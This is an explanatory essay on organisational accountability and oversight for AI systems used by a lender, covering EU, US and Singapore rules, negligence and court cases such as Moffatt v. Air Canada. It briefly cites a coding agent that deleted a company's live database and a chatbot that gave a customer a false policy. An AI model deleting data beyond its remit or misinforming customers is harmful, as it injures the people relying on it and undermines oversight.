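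If an agent can't meet the requirement, its provider has to change the agent or keep it out of high-risk uses. That is a burden on the provider, but it isn't a paradox. As Feng and colleagues argue, autonomy is a design decision, and the lender can make C wait for approval before any irreversible step. The objection is stronger if people approve dangerous actions as readily as Anthropic's testers did, because an agent could then meet a formal approval requirement while most harmful actions still went ahead.

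The more serious problem is that Article 14 may not apply to many agents. The Commission's draft guidelines could narrow this gap. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads them as treating a general-purpose system as high-risk if its documentation doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, and calls this a very significant expansion. A vendor could then add an exclusion to its documentation. A customer who used the agent to sift CVs despite the exclusion might become the provider, and would then have to design effective oversight for a system it had not built.

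Supervision is also divided. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office generally has sole authority over an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same corporate group developed both. C runs on another company's model, so a national authority would supervise the agent while the AI Office supervised the model. If C misread letters from borrowers in danger, each authority might need information about the part the other supervises to establish whether the model or the lender's instructions were at fault. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models could help a little. Kyrychenko and colleagues report that companies that sign it commit to giving businesses that build on their models up-to-date documentation within 14 days of a request. But C handles 4,800 cases a day, so it could handle another 67,200 during a 14-day wait.

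## What must the organisation answer for, and what must it be able to show?

Even if System C, the lender's hardship agent, falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, the lender has to answer for the harm C causes. Suppose C posts a repayment plan to the old address of a borrower who has left a violent partner, and the letter names her new employer. Several parties contributed to the mistake, but none of them chose to send that letter. The company that supplies C's language model didn't know anyone would use it for hardship cases. An engineer wrote C's instructions, a manager decided ordinary letters needed no approval, and a case worker was watching 600 cases an hour.

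### When nobody chose the action

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine the usual reason for blaming a machine's maker or operator, which is that they could predict and control what it did. A learning machine can behave in ways that its makers never specified and its operators can't foresee. Matthias concluded that in some of these cases nobody has enough control to deserve the blame.

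Autonomy and opacity both contribute to this gap. If C acts without approval, no employee has decided on the letter. If nobody can tell how C will read an unusual case, the people who set it up can say they had no warning.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign when many people each make a small part of a decision. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, when writing about public officials. The problem can arise without AI, as it did in Robodebt, but an agent involves more people in the decision, including some who work for other companies.

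When an automated system fails, the nearest human sometimes gets all the blame, even if she had little power to prevent the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

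In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Police said she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the tendency of people to become complacent when they watch a machine that rarely fails.

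The lender could create a crumple zone by accident. If it made a case worker approve every letter and gave her five seconds for each, she would have no realistic chance of noticing the problem with the letter to the old address. Her name would still be on it, and any inquiry would probably start with her.

### The decision to deploy

One reply to Matthias is that a person still chose to use a machine that nobody can fully predict, and can be asked to justify that choice. The lender's manager couldn't have predicted this letter, but she could have predicted that some letter would reach the wrong person. Before letting C write without approval, she could also have found out that it had handled only about six such dangerous cases.

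This reply works better for accountability than for blame. If the lender had tested C carefully and looked for signs of danger in every letter, perhaps nobody would deserve blame for the one it missed. The lender could still explain what happened, help the borrower move and pay for the harm. Employers already pay for many of the mistakes employees make at work, even when managers did nothing wrong.

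The reply also assumes that the person who decides can learn enough to decide well. A manager who buys System B, the credit model, can't examine it because its vendor keeps it secret, but she can ask for test results and refuse to buy without them.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to avoid liability by distancing itself from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The airline's website chatbot suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare after booking, but employees later told him that Air Canada didn't allow this. He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

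According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Moffatt had met all five parts of the test for negligent misrepresentation: the airline owed him a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, he relied on it, and he lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

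The correct rule was elsewhere on Air Canada's website, but the tribunal held that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, according to Business Law Today. The decision doesn't bind other courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental development, because earlier law focused on tools that follow pre-programmed steps.

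The chatbot's opacity didn't protect Air Canada, because anyone could tell the advice was wrong by comparing it with the airline's real policy. The tribunal didn't need to know why the chatbot gave it. The same reasoning would probably apply if C promised a borrower a three-month suspension and the lender then charged her for missed payments. It would help an applicant much less against B, because she would have no published answer to compare with a refusal.

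In a later American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the vendor of recruitment software after employers that used it had rejected more than 100 of his applications. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone acting on their behalf. In May 2025 it provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join his claim of age discrimination. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The rulings suggest that a vendor can share liability when its product does work that an employer's staff used to do, but not that the employer escapes liability.

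### Negligence and the cost of precautions

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the organisation took reasonable care. Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, an organisation is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. For a precaution that prevents only some of the harm, this is nearly the same as the test for whether a review is worth its cost (*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*), except that *L* is the loss to other people, such as applicants.

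Suppose B is wrong in 3 per cent of cases and a wrong refusal costs the applicant $1,700. If loan officers catch 30 per cent of errors and rarely spoil a correct decision, a $12 review prevents $15.30 of harm to applicants, and skipping it would be hard to defend. If they catch only 5 per cent, the review prevents $2.55 of harm, and skipping it would be reasonable, but the lender would then have to consider other precautions. Software that compares applicants' stated incomes with their bank records, for example, might cost 50 cents a case and prevent a tenth of the errors, or $5.10 of harm.

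Courts ask what a reasonable organisation would have done, and rarely do this arithmetic. They can treat industry practice and official guidance as evidence, so voluntary guidance can matter in court even though nobody has a legal duty to follow it.

Negligence claims also face limits unrelated to AI. In many common-law countries, courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss unless the parties had a special relationship, as Air Canada had with its customer. A refused applicant may have to rely on discrimination, consumer or data protection law instead.

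### What opacity makes hard to prove

Yavar Bathaee, a lawyer, argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that opaque systems undermine some of the law's basic tests. Laws against fraud, market manipulation and deliberate discrimination often require proof of intent. If B learns to give lower scores to people from one neighbourhood, its developers may not have intended this, and inspecting 800 decision trees cannot reveal an intention. Laws that prohibit unjustified discriminatory effects avoid this difficulty, because a claimant can compare results between groups.

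Causation is harder for individuals to prove. Suppose B refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that her version is more likely than not to be true. On these figures alone, each applicant can show only a 10 per cent chance that B wronged her, so none would win. The 100 who were wronged would bear losses of $170,000, and the lender would pay nothing. An applicant could strengthen her claim with evidence about her own case. If B approves her application when someone reruns it with her correct income, she has good evidence that the income error caused the refusal.

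Foreseeability is the third of Bathaee's concerns. An organisation is generally liable only for harm that it could reasonably have foreseen, and nobody foresaw that B would rely on a loan broker's name. How much this helps the lender depends on how a court describes the harm. English courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. It wasn't hard to predict that B would misjudge some group after conditions changed, even though it was hard to predict that B would misjudge this broker's customers after the broker dropped a check. Public incidents also make it harder to argue that harm was unforeseeable. After PocketOS lost its database for several days, a company that gives a coding agent unrestricted access to live data can't easily say that it couldn't have foreseen a deletion.

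Bathaee would keep the existing tests where AI only assists a human decision. Where AI acts autonomously, he would base liability on how transparent the system is, what constraints its makers or users placed on it, and how closely they monitored it. This gives organisations a reason to limit and watch systems they can't explain. He opposed strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault, because he thought it would discourage smaller companies from developing AI. But under his approach the injured person still has to find out what the organisation did, and the organisation holds most of the evidence.

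The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, eases the burden of proof for some kinds of harm. Member states must apply it to products sold after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or caused the damage, a court can presume either once the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help an applicant whose only loss was a refused loan. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have eased the burden of proof in claims based on fault.

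### How banks manage models they can't easily explain

Bank supervisors have worked on similar problems for longer than most regulators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on complex models that underestimated how many investments could fail together. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on "model risk". On 17 April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

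A bank first needs to know which models it has, so many banks keep an inventory of the models they are developing and using. The bank assesses each model's inherent risk, which rises with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. It also assesses how much depends on the model, based on the size of the portfolio it affects and the purpose it serves. Models that matter more get more rigorous oversight. The guidance also recommends assessing models together, because several that share the same data can fail at once.

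According to the guidance, good governance identifies who is responsible for each main task, from development to monitoring. The bank also needs "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. The tribunal members who rejected Robodebt's averaging lacked the standing to get it changed. At the lender, a statistician reporting to the manager who bought B would lack independence, and a junior analyst might lack standing.

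Validation tests whether a model works as expected, normally before its first use. If the bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. Validation includes comparing the model's predictions with what happened and assessing whether its design makes sense. For models whose design is hard to assess using theory, the guidance suggests using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others.

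Such a comparison could have exposed B's problem with the loan broker. The lender could fit a ten-factor scorecard to its loan records without using brokers' names, then score the last 1,000 applicants with both models. Suppose the models disagree about 60 applicants, and 25 of those came through one broker who supplied only a twentieth of the 1,000. By chance, about 3 of the 60 would have come through that broker. An analyst would have good reason to phone the broker, even though she still couldn't follow how B scored applicants.

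This regime offers ways to manage an opaque model without requiring anyone to understand all of it. It doesn't eliminate the risk, according to the guidance. For example, comparing the two models would not reveal a fault that they share.

### What changed in 2026

According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the main elements of the 2011 guidance remain, but banks have more freedom in how they apply them. A comparison by the consultancy Management Solutions notes that the 2011 guidance had no size threshold, whereas the agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance also defines a model more narrowly, excluding simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws several older documents,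 including 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

The agencies also state that the guidance doesn't set enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If the lender were a large American bank, the guidance would cover System B but not System A (the lender's affordability check) or System C. A has fixed rules that anyone can read. C, however, acts on borrowers' accounts without approval, and its novelty seems a reason to supervise it more, not less.

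A better argument for the exclusion is that some of the methods don't fit C. The lender can compare B's predicted defaults with actual defaults, but C produces letters and account changes, and no single outcome shows whether they were right. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that applying the old guidance rigidly to language models was slowing careful adoption, but objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. It argues that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge their agents.

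The objection is persuasive because much of the framework would need no new method. A bank can list its agents, name someone responsible for each and have an independent expert challenge the decision to use it. Only validation needs substantial rethinking. Under the guidance, a bank's general risk management should still determine the controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. In April, the OCC also announced that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

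### Singapore's guidelines

Singapore's AI risk management guidelines for the financial sector have covered agents from the start. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on them from November 2025 to January 2026 and issued them on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that institutions should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and those in Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Sections 3 and 4 cover oversight and risk management systems, while Sections 5 and 6 cover controls over a system's life cycle, as well as staff and technical capability.

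The draft's three basic measures of risk were impact, complexity and reliance. In its account of the draft, the compliance firm Waystone (2026) treats a model's opacity as part of complexity. Reliance is how far the institution depends on the AI, for example for the final decision, so it is close to autonomy. The US guidance also covers complexity, but has no separate rating for how much a system does without a person.

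On these three measures, B would rate high for impact and complexity. Its rating for reliance would depend on whether officers form their own view or follow its score. C would rate high for complexity and reliance, and its rating for impact would depend on which account changes it may make. The draft excluded tools that only apply predefined rules, so A would fall outside this regime as well.

MAS expects boards and senior management to oversee AI risks, with clear accountability. Institutions also remain accountable for AI that other companies develop or operate for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). MAS guidelines are not law, and ignoring them is not an offence. But MAS can consider an institution's compliance when it assesses how risky the institution is, so these guidelines have more force than the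 American ones are stated to have.

In July 2026, MAS began developing safeguards for AI agents with financial companies (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). It will consult in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has also warned that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed" (The Business Times, 2026, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*).

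### What the lender should be able to show

An organisation depends more on records and arrangements it made beforehand when people decide less and can explain less afterwards. The table lists six things the organisation should be able to show. The legal duties in the second column apply only to some systems and decisions. The expectations attributed to Singapore's draft in the third column come from the November 2025 consultation.

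| What to show | Law | Supervisory expectation | Good practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner who can stop the system | EU: competent overseers with authority over high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | US: named people for a model's main tasks. Singapore: clear accountability at senior level. | One named person for every system, with a stop control that works |
| A recorded reason for using it | EU and UK: an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data | US: a clear statement of purpose, and validation before first use | A comparison with a simpler model and with people working alone |
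| Logs that allow someone to reconstruct a decision | EU: logs of high-risk systems for at least six months | US: adequate documentation. Singapore's draft: reproducible, auditable development. | Logs that last as long as harm can come to light |
| Evidence that oversight works | EU and UK: evidence of real human involvement, if the organisation relies on it to avoid the rules on automated decisions | US: effective challenge and monitoring. Singapore's draft: regular review of oversight controls. | Planted errors, and audits with outside evidence |
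| Suitable contracts with vendors | EU and UK: a contract with any company that processes personal data on the organisation's behalf | US: validation of vendors' models. Singapore: accountability for other companies' AI. | Notice of updates, access for testing and a realistic liability cap |
| A route for appeal | EU and UK: human intervention and a chance to contest significant automated decisions | Not a specific part of the US guidance | An appeal against any serious decision, whoever made it |

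**A named owner.** American Banker asks whether a bank could immediately name the person, rather than the committee, accountable for each agent in a critical process. Naming an owner who has no budget or power could make things worse, because she would be another crumple zone. C's owner should be able to stop C without permission from the manager whose savings depend on it. She should also test the stop control regularly, to find any fault before an emergency.

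The lender should record its reasons for using a system, including what it knew at the start, which alternatives it tried, what error rate it was willing to accept and who agreed. For C, the record would show that the lender had almost no evidence about borrowers in danger. Someone would then have had to justify letting C write to those borrowers, or decide against it. The record also protects people from being judged with hindsight, because if a failure was unforeseeable, the lender can show what it had looked for.

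**Logs.** How much the lender has to record depends on whether it can repeat the decision later. It can rerun A or B with the applicant's data and the exact version used, though for B this requires the vendor to keep old versions. C may respond differently to the same letter on another day, so the lender has to save each step as it happens. At 12 steps a case, 4,800 cases a day produce 57,600 steps. If each step takes 5 kilobytes, a year's log comes to about 105 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

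Cost is therefore no reason to delete C's logs early. In England, people generally have six years to sue for financial loss caused by negligence. But the logs contain letters about illness, debt and violence, so keeping them creates a privacy risk. The lender should restrict who can read them and remove what it no longer needs to reconstruct a decision.

To show that oversight works, the lender needs to know what share of planted errors its officers catch, how many files they handle in a day, and what it changed when the results were poor. An override rate can't replace this evidence, and neither can an officer's signature, which shows that she approved a decision but not that she could have recognised a mistake in it.

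**Contracts.** The lender can't pass its accountability to a vendor, but its contract can give it a right to information and to some compensation. American Banker warns that vendors cap their liability at 12 months of fees. If B's vendor charges $60,000 a year and a faulty update wrongly refuses 500 applicants, causing $1,700 of harm to each, the lender could recover only about 7 per cent of the $850,000 total. Insurance may not cover the rest, because since January insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. This exclusion matters more for C than for B.

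Whoever hears an appeal needs the power to change the result and undo its consequences, such as a default notice. They also need to tell the system's owner what they found, because when one customer complains that a chatbot invented a refund policy, others have probably had the same advice and not complained.

These records can also be used against the organisation. If the lender finds that its officers catch 5 per cent of B's errors and changes nothing, an applicant's lawyer will ask why. Not measuring, which a cautious legal department might prefer, would be a poor defence, because a court can ask what the lender should have known as well as what it knew. It would also leave staff unprotected, because an officer who had 80 files a day and time to check only 40 needs the workload records to show that the mistake was not hers alone.
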